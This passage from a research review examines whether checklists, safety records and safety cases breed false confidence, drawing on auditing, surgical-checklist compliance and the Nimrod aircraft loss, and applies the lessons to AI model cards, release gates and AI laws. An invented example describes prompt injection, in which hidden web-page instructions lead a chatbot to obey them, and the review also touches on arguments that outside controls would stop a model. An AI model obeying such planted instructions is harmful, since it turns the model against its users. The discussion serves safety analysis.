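Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) make a similar distinction in their research review, *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*. They argue that much of the criticism applies to generic checklists whose users combine the answers in their heads. They think fraud checklists would work better if firms tailored them to the client and the task, and if auditors used a formal rule to combine the answers. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a result that supports the second suggestion. Auditors with an ordinary checklist were no better at assessing fraud, but those with a more advanced expert system were better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones.

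Auditors can base a formal rule on decades of known frauds, but AI developers have few serious incidents from which to work out how much a failed test should count. A rule that turns ten answers into a "risk score" of 23 out of 100 might therefore look more precise than the evidence justifies, and developers might rely on the score as the students relied on the flight computer.

Breaking a judgement into parts can weaken or strengthen auditors' response to fraud risk. Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found that auditors who rated the likelihood and the size of a risk separately were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than auditors who gave one overall rating. Yet in a 2013 experiment by Favere-Marchesi, audit managers who broke the fraud judgement into parts saw a greater need to revise their plans than those who only sorted the warning signs into categories. Many companies' risk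 registers have separate ratings for likelihood and severity, the same split that made auditors less concerned in the 2018 study.

How people use a checklist also matters. In most of these experiments, auditors with a checklist had to complete it, usually before making their judgement. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding made a checklist available but optional. Most of their experienced auditors ignored it, and a few used it at the end to review their work. The auditors who identified risks best tended to build a picture of how the client's business worked and keep searching until nothing in it seemed inconsistent. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors found more fraud risks when they had to connect the warning signs to what management was trying to achieve. Both results favour an aid that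 makes people explain how the facts fit together over one they can complete item by item.

### AI as the reviewer's aid

Reviewers increasingly get advice from language models, along with reasons for it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasons help people check such advice. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation.

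Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They outperformed people who worked alone, whether or not the recommendations came with explanations. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. Evaluators agreed with the AI most when its explanations were persuasive and consistent, which suggests that they took good writing as a sign of a sound recommendation. The researchers also saw signs that explanations may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

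These evaluators were screening proposals, and researchers do not yet seem to have run a comparable experiment on people who review AI systems. The tasks also differ in which mistake matters most. The evaluators were most inclined to follow the AI when it advised them to reject something, which in a safety review would make them more cautious. The danger for a model-card reviewer is being persuaded by a fluent explanation of why a model is safe. If a language model both drafted the card and recommended approval, the two documents would agree, but the reviewer might still need to check the test results to find out whether either was right.

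## What surgical checklists show about recorded and real compliance

The auditors in these experiments completed their checklists because researchers asked them to. At work, people can also tick a box for a check that nobody did. The best evidence on this comes from surgery, where researchers can compare hospitals' safety checklist records with what happened in the operating room. At one hospital in Copenhagen, nurses recorded 89% of the checklist items as complete, while researchers who watched videos of the same operations heard staff go through 47% of them.

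An AI company that counts its completed model cards could be misled in the same way. Researchers have much less evidence about whether such records also make staff feel too safe.

### The checklist and its three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three pauses. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, set out the items, of which these are examples:

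| Pause | When | What the team confirms aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | The patient's identity, the operation and where on the body it will be; allergies; whether the patient could lose a lot of blood |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the steps most likely to go wrong; whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | That no needle, sponge or instrument is missing; the label on any specimen; concerns about recovery |

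Most checklist items are meant to start a short conversation. If a patient might lose more than half a litre of blood, the team should check that fluids are ready and the patient has a suitable line into a vein. A surgeon who mentions a difficult step gives the anaesthetist time to prepare for it. A tick in the patient's file records that the conversation took place, but not what anyone said.

### Eight hospitals and a province

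Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been chance, but the fall in complications was too large for that.

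The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it. At one hospital, the rate barely changed (94.1% before, 94.2% after), but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations the checklist calls for may have helped there, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

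Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario, in Canada, required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it from July 2010, which gave researchers a chance to study it outside a pilot project. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, these were the results:

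| Outcome within 30 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals meanwhile reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period.

The checklist may still have saved lives. If the whole fall in deaths was real, about 64 fewer people died in those three months. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

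### The objections to the Ontario study

Defenders of the checklist replied that Urbach and colleagues had looked too early. Bryce Taylor and three colleagues argued this in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Two of the four had led Toronto's part of the eight-hospital study. The Ontario comparison covered months four to six after each hospital adopted the checklist. That is early, but Haynes and colleagues had started counting in the first week. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

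Taylor and his colleagues also objected that minor operations, in which hardly anyone dies, could have hidden a benefit in major ones. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases. But among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that was not statistically significant either.

The objection about training is stronger. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Several places that gave teams more support had better results. Taylor and his colleagues cite an 18% fall in deaths at American Veterans Affairs hospitals, where the programme combined team training with a checklist.

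The two sides debated again in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, where Alex Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande defended the checklist against David Urbach and Justin Dimick. Haynes and Gawande point to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But the programme had other parts, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the checklist.

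They also cite South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick reply that deaths did not fall across the state as a whole. Hospitals that volunteered for the programme and finished it may have been improving anyway.

A randomised trial avoids much of this problem. Researchers in Norway ran a stepped-wedge trial in two hospitals. Groups of staff started using the checklist at different times, in random order, and served as a comparison until then. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. According to Urbach and Dimick, critics object that people in the trial knew who was using the checklist, and that the researchers left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not followed it. Leaving them out could bring back the bias randomisation was meant to remove.

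The remaining objection is to the reported compliance of 98% or more, which nobody audited and which Taylor and his colleagues call suspect. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, where some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

### What the records missed

The Copenhagen study compared the two kinds of evidence for the same operations. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 gynaecological operations and counted an item as complete if somebody said it aloud at the right time. They then looked up what the nurse had ticked in the patient's electronic record. The hospital used its own version of the checklist, with 28 items. The figures for sign out in this table are shares of the operations that had one, according to each source:

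| Item | Ticked in the record | Heard on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign in) | 87% | 100% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss (sign in) | 69% | 4% |
| Patient's identity (time out) | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of critical steps (time out) | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthetist's review of critical steps (time out) | 89% | 22% |
| Team introductions (time out) | 96% | 7% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges (sign out) | 100% | 42% |
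| Equipment problems (sign out) | 95% | 8% |

Teams always confirmed the patient's identity, but nurses sometimes forgot to tick that item. The records were least accurate for items that required people to tell each other something. Nurses also recorded a sign-out in 42 of the operations, when only 36 had one.

We can work out from the published totals how little some ticks meant. Nurses ticked "team introductions" in all three operations in which researchers heard introductions at the time out, and in 40 of the 42 in which researchers heard none. In the terms used earlier for model cards, P(D|F) was 95%. Introductions took place in 7% of all the operations and in 7% of those with a tick, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the tick.

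Staff did more of the safety work than the gap suggests. They checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but usually without saying so. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to qualify as part of the sign out. The records most clearly overstated how much people talked. Even when staff did discuss an item, some people in the room were busy with something else and not paying attention, about a quarter of them at the time out and about a third at the sign out.

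This was one operating room, but researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere. When hospitals in Alberta adopted the checklist, they reported using it in nearly 100% of operations. According to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*, an audit by observers then found that staff had completed it properly in 41%. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. Colorado hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that staff used it inconsistently. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) followed up with 854 observations at ten hospitals, which confirmed the problem.

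*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but varied widely in how much of it they finished. A hospital that counts every started checklist as used can therefore report nearly full use in good faith.

Surgical teams can achieve high completion rates. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that teams at a Swiss teaching hospital fulfilled nearly every item in 96% to 100% of the 72 time outs observed. The observers stood in the room, and somebody remarked on their presence in about a fifth of their visits, so the teams may have followed the checklist more carefully than usual.

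### Why nurses tick the boxes early

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, studied how such records are made. They observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario between 2017 and 2019 and interviewed nurses on the spot. The province wanted to know the percentage of operations in which staff had used the checklist. The hospital took this figure from an electronic form that a nurse filled in, and nobody audited the result.

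Nurses often ticked every box on the checklist before the operation began. One showed a researcher a completed form while the team was still anesthetizing the patient, and explained, "We have a one hundred percent goal." Nurses agreed among themselves that teams never held the final debriefing, yet its box was always ticked.

The nurses had practical reasons for ticking "yes". A blank box produced an error report, sometimes three weeks later, when nobody could remember what had happened. The report went to the nurse who had finished the file, who might not have been in the room at the time. The form had a "no" option, but most nurses did not think they could use it, and one believed that the file could not be closed without a "yes". Ticking "no" would have meant accusing a surgeon of skipping a step, and some surgeons were hostile when nurses questioned them.

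This study shows how a hospital could report almost perfect compliance without any nurse believing the figure. It covers a single hospital, several years after the period that Urbach and colleagues examined, so it cannot establish that the province's earlier figures arose in the same way.

Hospitals have narrowed the gap by changing how teams work and by observing them. Alberta's health service repeated its audits every month and sent each hospital its results, and by 2014 observers found proper completion in more than 90% of operations. The auditors also recorded "good catches", such as an allergy the team had forgotten until the checklist came up, which helped persuade sceptical staff. Jain and colleagues trained teams, made specific people responsible for specific items and gave them a memory aid, and observed completion rose from 27% to 77%. A children's hospital described by ECRI (2014),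 an American patient-safety organisation, raised completion from 30% to 96% of operations in two years after adapting the checklist with its staff and spelling out who should do what.

### Three claims that people merge

People who discuss these studies often conflate three claims: that checklists do not work, that they work only if the team has the conversation they call for, and that recorded compliance makes staff feel safer than they are. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

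The Ontario study is the best evidence that checklists do not work, but it shows only that a province that ordered hospitals to use a checklist, and accepted their word that they had, did not get the large benefit it expected. The Norwegian trial found fewer complications, and even Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep the checklist because it improves teamwork. Replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) complain that hardly anyone considered the simplest explanation, that the early studies had exaggerated the benefit. The complaint is fair, because if every failure counts as evidence of poor implementation, no result could count against the checklist.

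More evidence supports the claim that the conversation matters, but most of it doesn't isolate the conversation's effect. After a Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, patients whose teams completed all of it had less than half the odds of dying that patients had before. Patients with a partly completed checklist did no better than before. But teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so the comparison makes full completion look more protective than it is. The programmes in Scotland, South Carolina and the Veterans Affairs hospitals also fit the claim, but none of them separated the conversation from everything else that changed. Researchers would have to randomise teams to a spoken or silent checklist to settle the question.

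The claim that checklists make staff feel too safe is the most relevant to false confidence, and it has the least evidence. *Surgical teams' attitudes and opinions towards the safety of surgical procedures* reports that after public hospitals in Brazil's Federal District introduced a checklist, the share of nursing staff who gave a favourable answer about safety in the operating room rose from 73% to 90%, and the share of anaesthetists rose from 63% to 82%. Surgeons' answers did not change significantly. An opinion survey cannot show whether operations had become safer, so it cannot show whether the nurses and anaesthetists were right to feel safer.

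Other staff are not easily reassured by checklists. In *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, a survey of children's surgeons, 94% said their institution complied with the checklist, but only 55% thought checklists improved safety. The Ontario nurses knew which boxes had been falsely checked. Haynes and Gawande report that in South Carolina, deaths fell most in the hospitals where communication and coordination had improved most, which suggests that teamwork is a better sign of safety than a completed form.

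None of these researchers asked staff how likely a serious error was and compared the answers with what happened to patients. The people most likely to be misled are probably those who see only the totals. Before the Copenhagen study, the hospital relied on electronic records to track its checklist use, and these gave a completion rate almost twice what the video showed. Managers in Alberta had a figure near 100% until they sent observers. Both cases show that managers had inaccurate figures to judge safety by, but not how safe they thought their operating rooms were.

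### Applying this to AI documentation

False ticks could easily arise the same way in an AI company. Suppose a release form has a required box for "team has discussed the safety test results". A junior engineer ticks it on Monday because the software will not accept the form otherwise, and the meeting planned for Thursday never takes place. The engineer knows this, but a director who sees complete forms for every release this year does not, and may be more confident because of them. Nobody seems to have compared AI companies' forms with recordings of their meetings, so how often this happens is unknown.

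Developers have one advantage over hospitals because a computer can log which tests ran, when, and on which version of the model. That should make a false claim about a test easier to catch than a false claim about a conversation. But as with the silent oximeter check in Copenhagen, a log can show that a test ran even if nobody discussed the result.

The comparison with surgery is weakest for the AI risks that are least understood. A surgical checklist item usually pairs a known error with a known remedy. Surgeons sometimes leave sponges inside patients, and counting the sponges catches this. Antibiotics given at the right time prevent many wound infections, so a hospital that really completes that item has good reason to expect fewer infections. Some AI checks are similar, such as checking that test questions were not in the training data. But no agreed procedure can establish that a model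 will behave the same way once it is in use, or that nobody will find a harmful use its developers never imagined. A team could discuss these risks at length, record the discussion accurately, and still have little idea how large the risks are.

Developers who document AI systems may therefore be easier to mislead than the nurses were. A nurse who ticks "team introductions" knows whether people gave their names, but a developer who writes "we considered possible misuse" after a ten-minute discussion may sincerely believe that the team has dealt with it, because the task doesn't define how much consideration is enough.

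## When a safety or compliance document becomes permission to proceed

Some safety documents control whether work can start. A construction crew may have to wait for a signed risk assessment, and an AI team may have to finish a model card before its company will launch the model. Everyone waiting then wants the document finished, whether or not it has helped anyone find a hazard.

### Enabling devices

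Hutchinson and colleagues call a written safety artifact an "enabling device" when it lets people start work by getting them past an organisational obstacle, such as a contract that requires a safety plan. Such a document can still describe the danger well. It becomes a problem if people keep using it to start work when it no longer relates to the danger. They then believe that someone has managed the risk, and the organisation may expose itself to more risk as a result.

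They describe four effects of such documents, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a company won't release a chatbot until the team has a plan for dealing with prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the chatbot obeys them. The team writes that a filter will block hidden instructions.

Nobody has tested the filter, so the plan is mostly speculation. But it now sits in a table with an owner and a due date, which makes the assumption that the filter will work look more solid than it did when an engineer suggested it over lunch. Writing the plan down also lets the team feel it has dealt with the problem when it hasn't. Finally, people start managing the plan instead of the risk, so the monthly meeting covers whether the plan is up to date but not whether the filter works.

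The LSE article on risk registers asks whether a company could list such a shift in attention as a risk in its own risk management system. It could, but someone would also have to keep that entry up to date.

Hutchinson and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure anyone's confidence. An engineer who knows that the plan is a formality isn't misled by it, just as the Ontario nurses knew which boxes were false. The theory applies best to people who only half know that the plan is a formality, or who join the project later and find the risk already marked as managed.

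### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

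Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Any engineer who studied how these three changes interacted could have noticed fuel and an ignition source in the same compartment.

Engineers had recently had a good opportunity to do so. From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

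Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, lets readers trace who believed what, and why.

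Those involved in the Nimrod's safety case already widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as "archaeological". The people who wrote the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe.

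Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it seems. If one refuelling in every 330 caused a fire, a fleet would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 refuellings without a fire. The record also covers only the conditions in which the aircraft had flown. The Nimrod had aged and gained new equipment since 1969, and the Air Force had begun to use it more heavily in the late 1990s.

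The safety case then turned this general belief into specific ratings. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was both. In the third phase, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team rated the remaining hazards itself, on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", although nobody had properly assessed the hazard in the meantime.

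| Who | Part in the safety case | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | Signed off BAE's work and rated the remaining hazards | BAE's assurances at handover meetings, and reports the team had not read carefully |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work | BAE's assurances, without having read any of the reports |
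| Staff at the Nimrod's home base | None | Nothing, since very few knew that the safety case existed |

The ministry's team and QinetiQ were, in Haddon-Cave's words, "lulled into a false sense of security". Each could take comfort from the other's signature, though neither had checked the work. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the ministry's team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if they had known what they later learned. The forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* includes a reposted BBC report of his evidence.

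BAE's part is harder to classify. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. Its staff therefore deceived the customer about how complete the work was, though they may have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. The inquiry is good evidence that a document can give false confidence to people who rely on it, but weaker evidence that writing one makes the writers more confident, because these writers were too confident from the start.

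The safety case also seems to have made little difference when new evidence arrived. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still four months from completion, but nobody considered what the rupture meant for it or for the rest of the fleet.

The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect example of an enabling device, because the aircraft was already flying. It gave people permission to keep flying the aircraft, but the Air Force might well have done so without it. Budget cuts, constant reorganisation and delays to the replacement aircraft also contributed to the accident. An inquiry that starts from a crash also can't show how many equally careless safety cases described aircraft that happened to be sound.

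### Whether arguing for safety biases the people who do it

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security and could become a "comfort blanket". He blamed the way people had used them, and called them invaluable when used properly. He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that elaborate diagrams of safety arguments give both makers and viewers a warm sense of over-confidence, even though the number of boxes is no guide to the quality of the argument.

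In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that setting out to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one already holds and neglect evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises two related complaints, that teams often write the case when the system is finished and that they treat it as a paperwork exercise.

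These problems reinforce one another. A team that must show its system is safe will look for supporting evidence. If the design is already complete, a serious contrary finding would mean an expensive redesign, so the team has a strong motive to explain it away. A reviewer then receives a long, one-sided argument and has to think of the missing objections without help. Writing the argument also takes time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

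Engineers have disagreed about how much of this to call confirmation bias. In 2014, Peter Ladkin argued on a system safety mailing list that the term covers only people who act on a belief and come to hold it more strongly because they experience the world as if it were true. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that psychologists do not define it that way. Ladkin also described a bias in which people may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it. Developers may be especially prone to this because they know best how hard they worked.

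Others on the list questioned whether safety cases deserve special blame. In the thread *NYTimes*, an engineer said that the safety case on a three-year railway project with 50 staff had helped people track which hazards they had dealt with as colleagues came and went. The engineer agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias, but saw it as a natural human failing that affects every kind of regulation. A team that follows detailed rules can just as easily look for signs that it has complied.

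Habli, Alexander and Hawkins give the fullest reply in *Safety Cases*. They reject some objections, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They think the same is true of most safety activities, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data. They would therefore ask whether, and when, safety cases work better than the alternatives.

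To find out, they want researchers to write down rival accounts of how safety cases affect engineers, including unflattering ones, and study which fits best. One hypothetical finding they offer, which bears on false confidence, is that contradictions found while writing a safety case might change the design engineers' view of how safe the system is, but only if the engineers respect the person who found them. If that were true, a laboratory that assigned its safety case to a junior employee would lose much of the benefit.

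This is a reasonable answer to Leveson, but it can't refute the charge until somebody does the research. All three researchers have a stake in the result because they work at York, where colleagues developed much of the method, but they say plainly that the practice might do harm. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran a narrower experiment on whether the notation people use influences the structure of their argument. The experiment can't establish whether writing the argument makes them underestimate the risk.

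The closest experimental evidence may come from an experiment in which auditors became more lenient after completing a disclosure checklist, mostly when the company's managers had hired them. Nobody had asked the auditors to argue that the accounts were sound, so the effect may be stronger in people who must argue for their own design.

### Disclosure as a moral licence

A document can also make someone feel permitted to do something they would otherwise be uneasy about. The best-known evidence is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest.

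Students estimated how much money was in several jars of coins, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars more closely and sent the estimators suggestions. The estimators earned more when they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

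| How advisers earned more | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the biased advice by another $4. The estimators became more sceptical and settled about $6 below the advice, instead of a little over $3. This wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates still rose by $1.33. They also earned less than the estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

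Cain and his colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount their advice. Or they may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers reported further experiments in which disclosure again made advice more biased, and found support for both explanations.

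Other researchers have had different results. Ismayilov and Potters summed theirs up in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers more often avoided a conflict when they knew they would have to disclose it.

Telling customers about a risk in an AI model is only partly similar to this. A developer who writes "may produce inaccurate medical information" on a model card has also given fair warning, and may feel less obliged to fix the problem or to discourage hospitals from using the model, which the developer profits from. But the students disclosed a motive, whereas the developer discloses a fault, which other people can test for and hold against the company. Strategic exaggeration also has no obvious counterpart here, because a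 developer who admits a fault isn't usually trying to persuade readers to accept an inflated number.

The experiments also measured advice, not beliefs about safety. An adviser who sends an inflated figure may know that it is inflated, and a developer who feels entitled to release a flawed model may still judge the flaw accurately. Disclosure would lead to false confidence only if the developer confused warning people with protecting them. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers do this.

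Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that the effect of disclosing a fault depends largely on whether the developer can remove it. A developer who can fix a fault in a week may do so to avoid having to publish it. But researchers do not know how to make a language model reliably truthful, so the developer may only be able to warn about that problem, and having given the warning may make release feel acceptable.

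### Model cards and risk reports as release gates

Many AI companies make documents part of a release gate, a set of conditions that a model must meet before launch. If a complete model card is enough to pass, every team will eventually pass, because a determined team can always complete a card. A complete card is then no evidence that the model is safe, even if passing the gate reassures people.

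A release gate can instead depend on what the tests found. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. A working gate should sometimes change what a company does, even when the change is burdensome, and this one did. However, the release still went ahead, and Anthropic both ran the gate and stood to gain from the launch.

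*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out several ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The first argument is the easiest to test. As models improve, developers have to rely on the others, which depend on how safeguards and the model will behave in untested situations.

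A team might treat a safety case as permission to proceed while remaining just as confident that its model is safe. Suppose it has released five models, none has caused a disaster, and it already has a template for the sixth safety case. The team may then assume that the sixth model will be safe anyway. But the earlier models may have been harmless because they weren't capable of much. If so, their record is poor evidence about a model that can run unsupervised for a day with access to the company's computers.

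British defence guidance from 2007 took the opposite approach, as Habli and colleagues explain. The more unfamiliar a problem and its solution, the more detailed and independent the argument and evidence should be. They also hypothesise that a clearer argument might make little difference to the safety of a conventional aircraft's braking software, which engineers understand well, but might reduce accidents in a pilotless aircraft that steers itself around an airport. Advanced AI resembles the pilotless aircraft, so the quality of its safety case may have a greater effect on how safe it is.

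A risk report, such as the one Anthropic published in August 2026, can cover models that people are already using. Like the Nimrod safety case, such a report may serve as permission to continue. Stopping would disrupt customers and revenue, so the people writing it have even more reason to find the remaining risk tolerable than they would before a launch.

### What the AI laws require

Governments are now making some of these documents compulsory. The main requirements, as of early December 2026, are:

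| Law | Main documents | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation of the model and its testing | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation before the system goes on sale | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
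| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

An amendment in force since July 27 postponed the European duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier of the new dates covers systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The state requirements and dates come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

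The European rules for high-risk systems fit the definition of an enabling device most closely, because a company may not sell such a system until its documentation exists. For most of the sensitive uses, the company also checks its own compliance, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and attaches the CE mark. The developer therefore writes the evidence, judges it, and gives itself permission to sell. The law also requires work beyond documentation, including risk management and human oversight, so a company that does this work will have learned something about its system by the time it signs.

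California's law is aimed partly at dishonest documents. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This is fair to developers, who would otherwise be afraid to write anything down. It also means the ban does little about false confidence. A falsely confident developer sincerely believes its reassuring statement, and a court may well find that belief reasonable if most of the industry shares it.

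Independent audits could help, depending on what the auditors examine. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that a former railway inspector had complained to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". They checked whether a company had followed its safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Illinois's auditors will face the same choice from 2028. If they check only compliance, a developer could pass by following its published framework, even if the framework left out the most serious risk.

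Incident reports are less likely to become permission to proceed, because a company writes them after something has gone wrong. They can also show a developer that an earlier assessment was mistaken, if someone compares the two. The Nimrod team had a chance to make that comparison in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on one aircraft while the safety case for the whole fleet was still unfinished.

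## Where AI documentation and observed behaviour have differed

People have compared the documentation of several AI systems with how the systems behaved, which nobody did for the Nimrod's safety case and its ruptured duct. Finding a difference doesn't settle whether the developer was falsely confident. A company whose figures were too favourable may have believed them, known that its test was weak, or published only the better part of what it knew. One therefore has to ask what was documented, what happened later, who noticed, and what the developer's staff thought at the time, which is usually the hardest of these to find out.

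### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals keep their patients' records in software from the American company Epic, which also supplies a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Lobentanzer (2026) in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found an accuracy of 0.63, plus or minus 0.01.

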